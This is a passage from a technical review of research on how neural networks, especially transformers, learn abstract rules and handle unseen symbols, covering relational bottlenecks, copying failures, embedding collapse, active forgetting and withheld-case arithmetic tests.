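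## Networks built to process relations apart from content

The identity terms help a transformer compare symbols, but its attention still passes each symbol's own vector on to later layers. Other researchers have built networks whose later layers receive only the results of comparisons. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, call this restriction a relational bottleneck. A network with this restriction has less to learn, because its later layers cannot base their answers on particular symbols.

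For an input x₁, …, x_N, the bottleneck passes on a value r(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each pair of items, usually the overlap between two learned vectors. The bottleneck suits any task whose answer depends only on these values, such as telling ABA from ABB, but not deciding whether a sequence starts with S. One simple design, CoRelNet, puts the overlaps in a table, much like the table of equal symbols in the transformer proof, and gives a second network only that table.

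### Comparison units

Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, required a network to get every clean example right, not just to respond differently to the two patterns. They used 12 one-hot letters, six for training and six for validation and testing, and tried feed-forward networks and three recurrent designs with many settings. Every network learned its training sequences perfectly, but on new letters they all scored 50% at telling ABA from ABB, no better than guessing. When the recurrent networks had to predict the third letter, they scored 0%, mostly because they predicted only letters from the training set.

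Accuracy was still 50% in another test, even though all 12 letters could appear in training. In this test, a sequence such as "ded" went into the test set while "ede" went into the training or validation set. However, only 132 ABA sequences exist with 12 letters, and the networks trained on about half of them, so they may have had too little data.

Weyde and Kopparti then added comparison units. For each pair of positions, one unit per letter computes |x − y|, where x and y are that letter's inputs at the two positions. Another unit adds up the results for that pair. With one-hot codes, the total is 0 if the two letters match and 2 if they differ.

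| Pattern | Positions 1 and 2 | Positions 1 and 3 | Positions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ABB | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Training cannot change this part of the network. When the totals were extra inputs alongside the letters, accuracy on ABA against ABB rose to 75%. When they were added to the hidden layer, all four kinds of network reached 100%. Weyde and Kopparti do not explain this difference. A likely reason is that units in the hidden layer connect directly to the output, where a single subtraction solves the task. The total for positions 2 and 3 minus the total for positions 1 and 3 is 2 for every ABA sequence and −2 for every ABB sequence.

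Predicting the third letter took more built-in structure. With the totals at the hidden layer, the best network reached only 22%. A further version reached 100%. It had fixed connections that copied an earlier letter by raising the probability of the letter in that position, so it only had to learn which position the next letter would repeat. This version also slightly improved prediction of characters in English text and notes in folk songs.

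Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, tested comparison units on a simpler task, deciding whether two lists of binary digits are equal. Ordinary networks stayed near 50% accuracy for lists of 2 to 100 digits. Using five hidden layers raised accuracy to 61%, and training on 95% of the available ten-digit data raised it to 68%. Networks with comparison units at the hidden layer reached 100% after training on 10% of the data.

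The units helped much less when the task needed other comparisons. Accuracy rose only from 50% to 58% when the network had to decide whether one list was the reverse of the other. Each unit compares digits in the same place, but this task requires comparing the first digit of one list with the last digit of the other.

These experiments do not show that ordinary networks need comparison units. Geiger and colleagues' fully connected networks learned to compare ten-number vectors almost perfectly without them. Kopparti and Weyde varied depth and width only on lists of three binary digits. There are just eight such lists, so their networks had very few matching pairs to learn from.

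### Sharing weights between positions or words

A network can also treat symbols alike by using the same weights for all of them. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* applies this idea to a five-digit version of Marcus's copying task, with the 16 even numbers for training and the 16 odd ones for testing. A convolutional layer computes each output digit as

yⱼ = … + w₋₁xⱼ₋₁ + w₀xⱼ + w₁xⱼ₊₁ + …

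with the same weights at every position j. To copy, the network needs a large w₀ and other weights close to zero. It can learn this from the first four digits, and the same weights then copy the fifth. Over 100 runs, the convolutional network copied every odd number correctly, while a fully connected network averaged 12%.

In the same paper, the network for ABA and ABB shares weights between words instead of positions. Each word in the vocabulary gets three numbers that show where it occurs. In "wo fe wo", "wo" gets 101 and "fe" gets 010, while in "wo fe fe" they get 100 and 011. The network applies two small sets of weights, called filters, to every word and keeps each filter's highest score. For example, if the filters have weights (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), their highest scores are 2 and 1 for "wo fe wo", and 1 and 2 for "wo fe fe".

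Renaming the words changes which word produces the highest score, but not the score itself. The network therefore satisfies the renaming condition whatever its weights are. It classified all the new sequences correctly, while the version without weight sharing scored 45%. The test had only four sequences, but the symmetry guarantees the same result for any others. But the same symmetry also prevents the network from learning a rule that depends on a particular word.

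### A memory between two streams

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network handles a wider range of rules. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, designed it with two separate streams. In one, an encoder turns each image into an embedding. In the other, a controller, which is a long short-term memory network, produces the answer. The streams meet only in an external memory. Each memory entry pairs an embedding with a tag, a vector from the controller that refers to the image without describing it. The network processes each image as follows:

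1. The encoder computes the image's embedding, z.
2. The network measures the overlap between z and every stored embedding, and turns the overlaps into weights wᵢ that add up to 1.
3. It stores z together with a new tag from the controller.
4. At the next step, the controller receives

   g × the sum over stored entries i of wᵢ(kᵢ, cᵢ),

   where kᵢ is the tag, cᵢ is a confidence value that shows how good the match was, and g is a learned number between 0 and 1.

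If the images are a dog, a cat and the same dog, the third image matches the first, so the controller receives the first tag. It also receives the first tag for a plane, a car and the same plane. Webb and colleagues found that a trained network's tags for the first three positions were nearly the same for training images and new ones.

They tested the network on four tasks, using 100 images of different written characters:

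- **Same-different.** The network judges whether two images are the same.
- **Match-to-sample.** It chooses which of two pairs has the same relation, same or different, as a third pair.
- **Distribution of three.** A row shows three images and a second row shows two of them. The network chooses the missing one from four options.
- **Identity rules.** A row follows ABA, ABB or AAA, and the network chooses the image that makes a second row follow the same pattern.

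The researchers tested the networks only on images withheld from training. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs for the hardest conditions. The relation network in the last column applies one small network to every pair of items and adds up the results. Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks and 25% on the others.

| Task | Images withheld | Training problems | Symbol binding | Transformer | Long short-term memory | Relation network |
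|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | 95 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 69.4% | 99.9% |
| Same-different | 98 | 4 | 100% | 72.3% | 54.8% | 66.8% |
| Match-to-sample | 95 | 480 | 95.0% | 79.8% | 60.7% | 79.6% |
| Distribution of three | 95 | 360 | 99.7% | 32.1% | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| Identity rules | 95 | 8,640 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 41.4% |

With 85 images withheld, the gap was much smaller. The transformer scored between 92% and 100% on all four tasks after training on only 15 images.

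All the networks in the table also normalised each number in the embeddings by subtracting its average over the images in the problem and dividing by the spread. Without this step, the symbol binding network scored 50% on same-different even when no images were withheld, although it still reached 95.2% on identity rules with 95 images withheld. Normalisation may come close to solving same-different by itself, because subtracting the average leaves only zeros when the two images are identical, but not when they differ. The perfect scores on this task are therefore weak evidence that the memory is useful.

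The results on the last two tasks are stronger evidence. Webb and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with fixed random weights, which removes any help from learned visual features. With 95 images withheld, the symbol binding network then scored 100% on identity rules, while the transformer scored 27.5%.

A related version can also produce an image as its answer. In *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) withheld up to 97 of 100 items from training on the distribution-of-three task. After training on 36 problems that used only three items, their network was nearly perfect on problems using the other 97. However, its encoder and decoder had already trained on all 100 items, so the network had encountered the withheld items before, though not in this task.

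When Sinha and colleagues withheld 95 images and trained all the parts of the network together on the rest, the network still chose correctly among four options. It failed when it had to generate a withheld image, presumably because its decoder had never learned to produce one.

### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, brought the bottleneck into the transformer. In ordinary attention, position i receives

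Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v(xⱼ),

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and v(xⱼ) is the value, which carries the content of xⱼ. In relational cross-attention, it receives

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ.

The tag sⱼ is a learned vector that, in the simplest version, depends only on the position j. Suppose a head attends equally to all copies of the current symbol. At the third position of YZY, ordinary attention gives v(Y), which identifies the symbol. Relational cross-attention gives ½s₁ + ½s₃, which shows only that positions 1 and 3 match and is the same for any ABA sequence. For YZZ, it gives ½s₂ + ½s₃.

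The network may still treat some symbols differently, because its attention weights depend on learned queries and keys. A new symbol gives the right result only if the learned comparison works for it. In another version, the network selects tags partly by content, which weakens the bottleneck.

The Abstractor can learn relations that have a direction because it uses separate queries and keys. Altabaa and colleagues gave 64 random vectors a fixed order and trained networks to judge which of two came first. The Abstractor learned this, but the standard CoRelNet could not, because it compares vectors by their overlap, which is the same in either order.

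The main test of the Abstractor was sorting sequences of ten objects drawn from a set of 48. It needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer. It also beat an otherwise identical model that used ordinary cross-attention, so the gain came from the tags and not from the extra layers. Training first on a similar sorting task sped up the Abstractor's learning but not the transformer's.

A mixed design, in which the output layers also received ordinary content, did better than transformers, including one with about the same number of parameters, on five kinds of mathematics problem, such as solving equations and expanding polynomials. The sorting tests showed faster learning, but they used familiar objects in new sequences, so they did not test performance on unseen symbols.

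### Learning from less data and learning at all

Webb, Sinha and Cohen conclude that human-like abstraction requires the ability to bind variables, which means temporarily linking a placeholder to a value. Even if that is right, their experiments do not show that designers must build in a separate memory for it. The relation network scored below 50% on identity rules with 10,000 training problems but 99.7% with 100,000, when at least half of the images were withheld from training. Webb and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a Neural Turing Machine, whose memory does not separate tags from content, generalised to new random vectors after training on a dense sample of them.

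In a later review, Webb and colleagues claim more modestly that the bottleneck reduces the data a network needs. They accept that large language models have acquired abstract abilities without one, but point out that these models train on far more text than a person meets in a lifetime. Altabaa and colleagues also accept that transformers can learn relational tasks with enough data. The more modest claim fits the evidence better, including the proof that a simplified transformer can classify unseen symbols if its training data are diverse enough.

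Built-in structure makes a larger difference for fully connected networks with one-hot inputs, because no amount of data on familiar symbols is enough for them to apply a rule to unfamiliar ones. Sharing weights between words removes this limit. A transformer already shares an embedding table between positions, so adding a bottleneck mainly helps it learn more efficiently.

### Networks that cannot depend on names

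More recent work aims to make a network treat renamed inputs alike while still handling symbols with fixed meanings. Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, divide the embedding of each replaceable symbol into a learned part that all such symbols share and a random part that differs for each symbol. The random part is redrawn at every training step, so the network can use it to tell symbols apart within an input but cannot memorise it. A symbol added after training needs only a new random part. However, different random draws can produce different answers.

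Işık and Li remove the randomness. Their transformer makes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each replaceable symbol. In each stream, it marks that symbol as "this one" and every other replaceable symbol as "another one". For the formula "a and not b", the two streams are:

- for a, "this one and not another one"
- for b, "another one and not this one"

Every stream uses the same weights. The network relates the symbols to each other by averaging the streams, except at positions that hold a replaceable symbol, where it uses the state from that symbol's own stream. To produce an output, it takes the score for a from a's stream and the score for b from b's stream, and averages the scores for words with fixed meanings, such as "and". Because swapping a and b only swaps their streams, the averages stay the same and the renaming condition holds.

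Işık and Li tested the design on finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula and on finding a sequence of events that satisfies a formula about time. In one condition, they renamed the symbols in the 800,000 training examples so that the symbols always first appeared in the same order in the answer. A network could then rely on that order instead of the logic. In another, they kept only a tenth of the examples.

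| Training data | Network | Logical formulas | Formulas about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary transformer | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| Fixed symbol order | Ordinary transformer | 41.6% | 34.1% |
| Fixed symbol order | Transformer with random renaming in training | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| Fixed symbol order | Random embeddings | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| Fixed symbol order | Separate streams | 98.0% | 98.2% |
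| One tenth | Ordinary transformer | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| One tenth | Transformer with random renaming in training | 57.5% | 89.5% |
| One tenth | Random embeddings | 55.2% | 87.3% |
| One tenth | Separate streams | 70.4% | 93.5% |

Randomly renaming the training examples recovered most of the accuracy that the ordinary transformer lost to the fixed order, without any change to its design. The streams still did better, especially with little data. After training on formulas with up to five replaceable symbols, the best versions of the streams averaged 95% on logical formulas and 90% on formulas about time when tested on longer formulas with up to ten. The other methods did about as well on the formulas about time, probably because relations between symbols matter less there.

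A model can answer correctly without answering consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 99.73% of the logical formulas, but its alpha-covariance was only 1.03% on formulas with five replaceable symbols. Each of these formulas has 120 renamings, so the score corresponds to about 119 different answers on average. Most of these answers could still be correct, because many formulas have several solutions, and some of the variation may come from randomness in the model's text generation.

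This guarantee comes with two limitations. Attention takes time proportional to SL² for S streams and an input of length L, so a program with hundreds of variables could take too long to process. Işık and Li tested up to ten streams. The network also creates its streams from the input, so it cannot output a replaceable symbol that the input does not contain. For example, it can copy an unseen variable name from a formula but cannot invent one for a new proof or program.

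## Why transformers fail to output unseen symbols, and what repairs it

A transformer may work out that a program prints the value of its first variable and still fail to output that value if it is a symbol that never occurred in training. Classification with fixed labels avoids this problem because every label occurs in the training data, and Guan and Bradic limit their theory to such tasks. When the answer is itself a symbol, the model has to identify the right one and then score it above every other token in the vocabulary.

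That score is the dot product of the model's final hidden vector and the token's unembedding. An unseen token is never the correct answer in training, so every training step lowers its score on hidden vectors like the ones seen so far. Training kept the last output unit near 0 in Marcus's copying task in the same way.

### Copying a single symbol

Boix-Adserà and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the model must output the single symbol it is given. It might train on A, B and C, each paired with itself, and then be tested on D. They prove that if a transformer's embeddings are long enough, its error on D does not fall at the start of training, even while its error on the training symbols does.

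Their transformer has only an attention layer, and it uses one table for embeddings and unembeddings. With a single input symbol, attention has nothing to choose between. Leaving aside position codes, the score of output j for input i is therefore

eⱼᵀ M eᵢ,

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two embeddings and M is the sum of the heads' value-output products. To copy D, the model needs a large e_Dᵀ M e_D. Training on A adds roughly a multiple of e_A e_Aᵀ to M, which raises D's score by that multiple times (e_D · e_A)². For random embeddings with 128 entries, this square averages 1/128. A step that raises A's score by 1 therefore raises D's by about 0.008, and the effect vanishes as the embeddings get longer.

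The proof keeps the number of training symbols fixed while the embeddings grow. By the same rough calculation, many training symbols could make up for the small overlaps. With 1,280 training symbols and 128-entry embeddings, each training symbol gains 1 from its own example and about 10 from all the others, and D also gains about 10. This fits the experiments of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, in which copying got worse as the embedding dimension grew.

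The informal summary that large transformers fail at copying is broader than the proof, which covers only the very start of training. Experiments show the failure in longer training runs.

The repair adds an identity term, bI, to each head's value-output product, where b is a single trainable number. This adds b(eⱼ · eᵢ) to the score, which favours the output that matches the input. Training on A, B and C raises b, which helps with D just as much. The proof shows that, in the limit of very long embeddings, the errors on the training symbols and on D initially fall at the same rate when only the b values are trained. With longer inputs, a head copies the symbols it attends to, so the model can still learn what to copy.

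### How unseen symbols become alike

When a problem contains several unseen symbols, the model must also tell them apart. Training makes this difficult because the unembeddings of unseen tokens become nearly identical, which Lazić and colleagues call collapse.

They prove a lemma for gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Let uᵢ and uⱼ be the unembeddings of two tokens that are never the correct answer in training. After one step,

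new distance between uᵢ and uⱼ ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance.

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay strength, r is the maximum length of the hidden vector, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. The distance must shrink whenever r²p is less than λ. This eventually happens if the model fits its training data well, because p then approaches 0.

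As an invented example, let η = 0.01, λ = 0.11 and r²p = 0.01. The factor is then 1 − 0.0011 + 0.0001 = 0.999. After 1,000 steps, at most about 37% of the original distance is left, and after 5,000 steps less than 1%.

The lemma does not fully explain the collapse, because the unembeddings also come to point the same way, and weight decay alone shrinks vectors without changing their direction. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), the unembeddings align because each training step pushes every untrained token's unembedding away from the model's average output vector. Land and Bartolo use the shared direction to find poorly trained tokens in existing models.

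Lazić and colleagues also measured the collapse under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay that is common for training transformers. It occurred even without weight decay, where the lemma does not guarantee it. In their main experiments, the learning rate was at most 0.0001 and λ was 0.001, so weight decay would have removed only about 0.5% of the distance in 50,000 steps. The optimiser is a more likely cause. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so even tiny gradients produce steps of ordinary size. Since the gradients for all unseen tokens point in much the same direction, the tokens would move together.

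If a model uses the same embedding table for input and output, collapse also affects how it represents unseen tokens in its input. Land and Bartolo point out that with separate tables, only weight decay affects the input embedding of a token that never occurs in training. Such a model could still tell unseen symbols apart in its input, but would have trouble producing them.

### Logic problems with withheld symbols

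To test possible repairs, Lazić and colleagues trained 10-layer transformers on logic problems. Each problem contains some facts, some rules of the form "if A and B then C", and a statement that the model must judge true or false. Each statement is written as a single token, called a predicate. Before answering, the model had to write out its reasoning by repeatedly applying rules to the known facts, so it had to copy predicates as well as recognise them.

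The training problems used 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 predicates, and another 100 tokens never occurred in training. Each test had 2,048 problems. In one test, only the predicate in the question was unseen, and in another, all the predicates were unseen.

The standard transformer did well with familiar predicates but failed both tests with unseen ones. When an unseen predicate appeared in a rule, the model often replaced it with a familiar one. For example, it rewrote a rule that "enchanting" implies an unseen symbol as "if enchanting then perfect". It also often omitted unseen predicates from its list of facts. As a result, it missed reasoning steps, and most of its errors were answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

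One repair was copy attention, a variant of the idea behind the bI term. A separate set of heads computes

z = the sum over input positions i of aᵢ e(xᵢ),

where aᵢ is the attention to position i and e(xᵢ) is the original embedding of the symbol there. The model adds z to its final hidden vector just before scoring the tokens. The symbol's embedding thus reaches the output without passing through the layers in between, which might distort it.

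In the other repairs, Lazić and colleagues either froze the embeddings at their random starting values or reset them to new random values every 100 steps. The resets either continued throughout training or stopped after the first 10,000 of the 50,000 steps.

| Embeddings | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with one or all predicates unseen | Handles one unseen predicate if training predicates are diverse enough, but fails when all are unseen |
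| Frozen | Handles unseen predicates | Handles them with higher accuracy or fewer training predicates |
| Reset throughout | Handles them if training predicates are diverse enough | Handles them with less diversity |
| Reset only early on | Accuracy collapses after the resets stop | Handles them except with the smallest training vocabulary |

Copy attention lets a transformer output an unseen token, but it cannot pick the right one if several look the same, which is why it was enough for problems with one unseen predicate but not for problems made up entirely of them. Even with one unseen predicate, the success could be temporary. Models trained on 600, 2,400 and 9,600 predicates all copied the unseen symbol early in training, but only the model trained on 9,600 still did so at the end.

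Two results complicate this explanation. First, when the resets stopped early, the unembeddings of unseen tokens became similar again, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). The model with copy attention could still tell them apart, apparently because its attention was sharp enough to pick up the small remaining differences. So collapse makes the task harder but doesn't guarantee failure. Second, freezing or resetting only the predicates' embeddings worked less well than freezing or resetting those of every token, which Lazić and colleagues did not expect and could not explain.

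In ordinary language modelling, a word's embedding needs to carry information about its meaning, and small transformers trained on web text made considerably worse predictions when their embeddings were frozen. Copy attention slightly improved their predictions, so it is the easier of the two repairs to add to a general-purpose model.

### Active forgetting

Resetting embeddings during training is known as active forgetting. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) to help a model trained on English adapt to other languages. They reset the embeddings, but not the other weights, every 1,000 updates. For each new language, they then froze the other weights and learned new embeddings from 5 million tokens of text.

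Average accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 53.3% to 62.7% across the languages tested. Accuracy in English fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.1%. The proposed explanation is that the rest of the network cannot rely on particular embedding values if those values keep disappearing.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could still do a task with unseen symbols. They replaced a symbol's embedding with a random vector, so that only the context showed the symbol's role. In one test, they replaced the noun and the adjective in sentences such as "the dog is happy", then used a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which was which. They tested versions of BERT, an early language model, saved at many points during training. The classifier's accuracy rose early in BERT's training and then fell to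 chance.

They found a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B, a model that generates text. It had to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are" with Z. When X was an unseen token, the model's accuracy rose and then fell below chance, while its accuracy with ordinary letters became nearly perfect. The correct answer was always a familiar letter, so an inability to output unseen symbols did not cause this failure.

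The ability to handle new random vectors probably fades because the embeddings begin to encode part of speech. At the start of training they are random, so the network can identify a noun only by its place in the sentence. As training continues, nouns and adjectives form separate clusters, and the rest of the network can use these clusters instead of word position. A new random vector belongs to neither cluster. In a small transformer trained on an artificial version of the task, the ability disappeared just as a classifier became able to separate nouns from adjectives by their embeddings alone.

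The artificial task also required copying. Given "dog is happy" and the query "dog", the model had to output "happy dog dog". The study therefore seems to include a copying task, although Lazić and colleagues describe it as leaving such tasks out. Accuracy on unseen symbols peaked early and then dropped to zero with standard training, but became nearly perfect with a reset every 1,000 steps.

Resetting the embeddings throughout training prevents the model from storing anything useful in them, so Anand and colleagues also tried temporary forgetting, which stops the resets partway through. The model then memorised the roles of common symbols but still used context for rare and unseen ones. A stronger penalty on large weights did not have this effect.

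These results seem to conflict with the logic experiments, in which a standard transformer lost the ability once the resets stopped. The tasks and models differed, but the way of testing may matter more. At test time, Anand and colleagues gave unseen symbols new random vectors that had not been through training. Lazić and colleagues used the withheld tokens' own vectors, which had collapsed again by then. A model can therefore pass the first kind of test and fail the second. Collapse also cannot fully explain why forgetting helps, because forgetting helps even with vectors that never collapsed.

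Models trained with forgetting did well on vectors from the distribution used for the resets, but only partly generalised to vectors from other distributions.

A further variant works on a model that has already been trained. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At each step they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, then restored the original table. Accuracy on the "All X are Y" task with an unseen X rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters changed only from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. GPT-2 was evidently already capable of following the argument, and needed training on unfamiliar vectors more than a new design.

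### Doing without fixed embeddings

Random vectors can also replace learned embeddings completely. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes a model that assigns each token a new random vector for every sequence. The model must infer a token's meaning from how it recurs in the text, much as a person solves a substitution cipher. Given a long enough context, it predicts text about as well as a standard model.

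The partly random embeddings of Işık and colleagues also let a model output new symbols, because it uses the same embedding table for input and output. On a copying task, their model was perfect on strings that were longer or had more distinct symbols than any training string. But someone has to specify in advance which symbols are replaceable. Işık and colleagues note that this is unsuitable for much of natural language, and even for some code, where names like "electricity bill" and "water bill" carry useful information.

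### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Google's Gemma 3 models use the same embedding table for input and output. Their vocabulary of 262,144 tokens includes 99 that Google left unused so that developers could give them a meaning later. Lazić and colleagues compared these 99 with 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens in the versions trained to follow instructions. The last two columns give the average cosine similarity within each group.

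| Parameters | Numbers per embedding | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are more alike at every model size, but they come close to pointing the same way only in the smallest model. A similarity of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, and 0.24 to about 76 degrees. The unused tokens should therefore be fairly easy to tell apart in the larger models.

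Lazić and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems with 80 predicates. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the predicates were English adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. The test problems were new but used the same predicates as the training problems, so the experiment measured how quickly the model learned to use the tokens, not whether it could handle unseen ones.

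Collapse may have caused the delay, but adjectives and letters also had the advantage of well-trained embeddings. A fairer comparison would first give the unused tokens separate random vectors, then measure how much of the delay remained. Developers who want to use such tokens could also try giving them random vectors, since this takes almost no effort.

### New names made from familiar tokens

Most users never enter a token that the model didn't see in training. Language models split text into pieces, so a newly invented variable name usually becomes a sequence of familiar tokens, each with a trained embedding and unembedding. To copy the name, the model has to output familiar tokens in a new order, which is much easier than outputting an unseen token.

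Poorly trained tokens occasionally appear in ordinary text. The program that splits text into tokens often learns its vocabulary from different data than the model does, so some tokens hardly ever appear in the model's training. Land and Bartolo searched for them in many models, using repetitive prompts that make a model repeat almost any normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. One example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. These tokens show that the copying failure occurs in real language models, although it affects few inputs.

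Models make other errors when names consist of several tokens. In a smaller experiment, Lazić and colleagues built predicates from the 26 letters, with each letter as one token, and withheld half of the names from training. The models did well on new names of familiar lengths but worse on names just one letter longer than any in training. Models trained on names of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer names short, while those trained on names of up to four or five letters sometimes confused two names that began with the same letters. The models had seen every letter in training, so neither collapse nor a learned avoidance of unseen tokens can explain these errors.

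## Tests that withhold cases but no symbols

A network that fails on an unseen symbol may have learned the rule but lack usable vectors for that symbol. Another kind of test avoids this problem by including every symbol in the training data but withholding some of the inputs that the symbols can form. For example, the training data might include many sums with 45 and many with 52, but not 45 + 52. A new combination of familiar symbols is the easiest of the four grades of novelty, but researchers can make it much harder by withholding a whole region of inputs or one line of the rule.

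Withholding cases at random is a weak test of whether a network has learned a rule. If researchers withhold a random fifth of all two-digit sums, the rest still contain every step of column addition. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports that a simple table of these steps gets every withheld sum right, but fails when the withheld sums share particular digits or carries. A network tested on a + b may also have seen b + a in training. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) examines modular addition, which gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. In one random split, about a third of the withheld pairs appeared in the training data in reverse order.

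### Leaving out a square

*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter method called leave-square-out. All sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 form a grid of 10,000 points. The researchers removed the square in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, which contains 441 sums, including both orders of each pair. They then trained a model on the remaining sums and tested it on the removed ones. The gap should not affect a model that has learned to add, but a model that relies on similar sums should do worst in the middle of the square, where the nearest training example is 11 steps away.

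Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on five tasks: ordinary addition, addition modulo 113, addition in base 9, the formula a + 2b + 3, and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. When they split the data randomly and trained on 70% of it, the models scored 100% on every task. When they instead withheld a square block from the grid of number pairs, the models trained on more than 95% of the data but still failed in the middle of the square, though they got cases near its edge right. The failures also appeared when the researchers moved the square or balanced how often each number occurred in training. In ordinary addition, the failures disappeared when the side of the square shrank from 20 to 10.

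Larger models did better, though not consistently:

- GPT-2-medium, with 355 million parameters, generally beat GPT-2, with 124 million, on squares with sides of 20 or more. It still had holes.
- Llama-2-7B, trained from random weights on base-9 addition, scored 30.2% inside the square and 92% on a random split.
- GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned on base-9 addition of numbers below 700, scored 97.5% inside a square with sides of 300, against 99.98% on a random split. Its errors left a small hole.

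Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 can use more distant training cases. This is possible, but it weakens the hypothesis that models rely on similar cases, because almost any success could then count as such reliance.

The pre-trained Llama-2-7B showed no clear hole in base-9 addition after fine-tuning. The researchers then replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. After fine-tuning on this version, the model did show a hole. The two tasks have the same structure, so the model's earlier success probably depended on what it had already learned about digits.

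### Step-by-step answers

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out each step of column addition before giving the answer. This greatly improved accuracy on the larger squares and changed the shape of the holes. The model could now add 42 + 43 but failed on 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column.

The withheld square explains the difference. It contains every sum of two numbers in the forties, so the training data had no examples of 4 + 4 in the tens column. The data included 4 + 4 in the units column, in sums such as 14 + 24, but that column never receives a carry, so the step 4 + 4 + 1 was absent from training.

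The researchers conclude that the model was repeating steps it had seen. But under their own definition of rule-based reasoning, a model can memorise a finite set of basic steps, as people memorise single-digit sums, provided that the training data cover them, and these data did not cover them all. The model may well have learned the column procedure but lacked one line in its table of single-digit sums, which is a smaller failure than being unable to add.

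Models did better when the researchers put a program for column addition in the input and trained them to quote each instruction as they carried it out. After training on 100 examples with one to five digits, GPT-3.5 scored over 95% on 12-digit sums. However, this experiment tested longer inputs rather than a missing square, and the model didn't have to discover the rule.

The network's design can also matter. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, repeated the test on modular addition and on the formula a + 2b + 3. OLMo-1B, a pre-trained transformer with about a billion parameters, had a hole where accuracy fell to nearly zero. A similar model with sine and cosine functions built into its attention had no obvious hole. These functions are periodic, which suits modular addition especially well, so the result may not extend to other kinds of rules.

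### When several rules fit the remaining cases

Withholding cases can leave the correct rule undetermined. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each +1 or −1, and the answer is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. This is the logical function XOR with different labels, and the product x₁x₂ computes it. If the training data omit the case in which both inputs are −1, the formula x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the other three cases equally well. For the missing case it gives −3, which has the wrong sign.

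Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, prove that some simple networks learn the lowest-degree formula that fits their training data (roughly, the one that multiplies the fewest inputs together). They found the same tendency in transformers. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained transformers on this matching task with one of the four cases withheld. Over five runs, the models scored 100% on the three familiar cases and 0% on the missing one. Adding an adjustable attention mask raised the score on the missing case to 100%, but the researchers had designed the mask's starting pattern to suit the task.

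The tendency to learn the lowest-degree formula that fits the training data has exceptions. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a transformer learned to output 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the lowest-degree formula would ignore them, but the transformer gave the correct answer every time one of them was 0. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe also found that the tendency can disappear when the inputs are plain integers.

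### A missing line of the XOR table

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) withheld one line of a rule but left indirect evidence about it in the training data. The task was to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update together at each step. Each cell's new value is the XOR of its own value and its two neighbours' values, so it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The rule has eight lines, one for each combination of the three values from 000 to 111.

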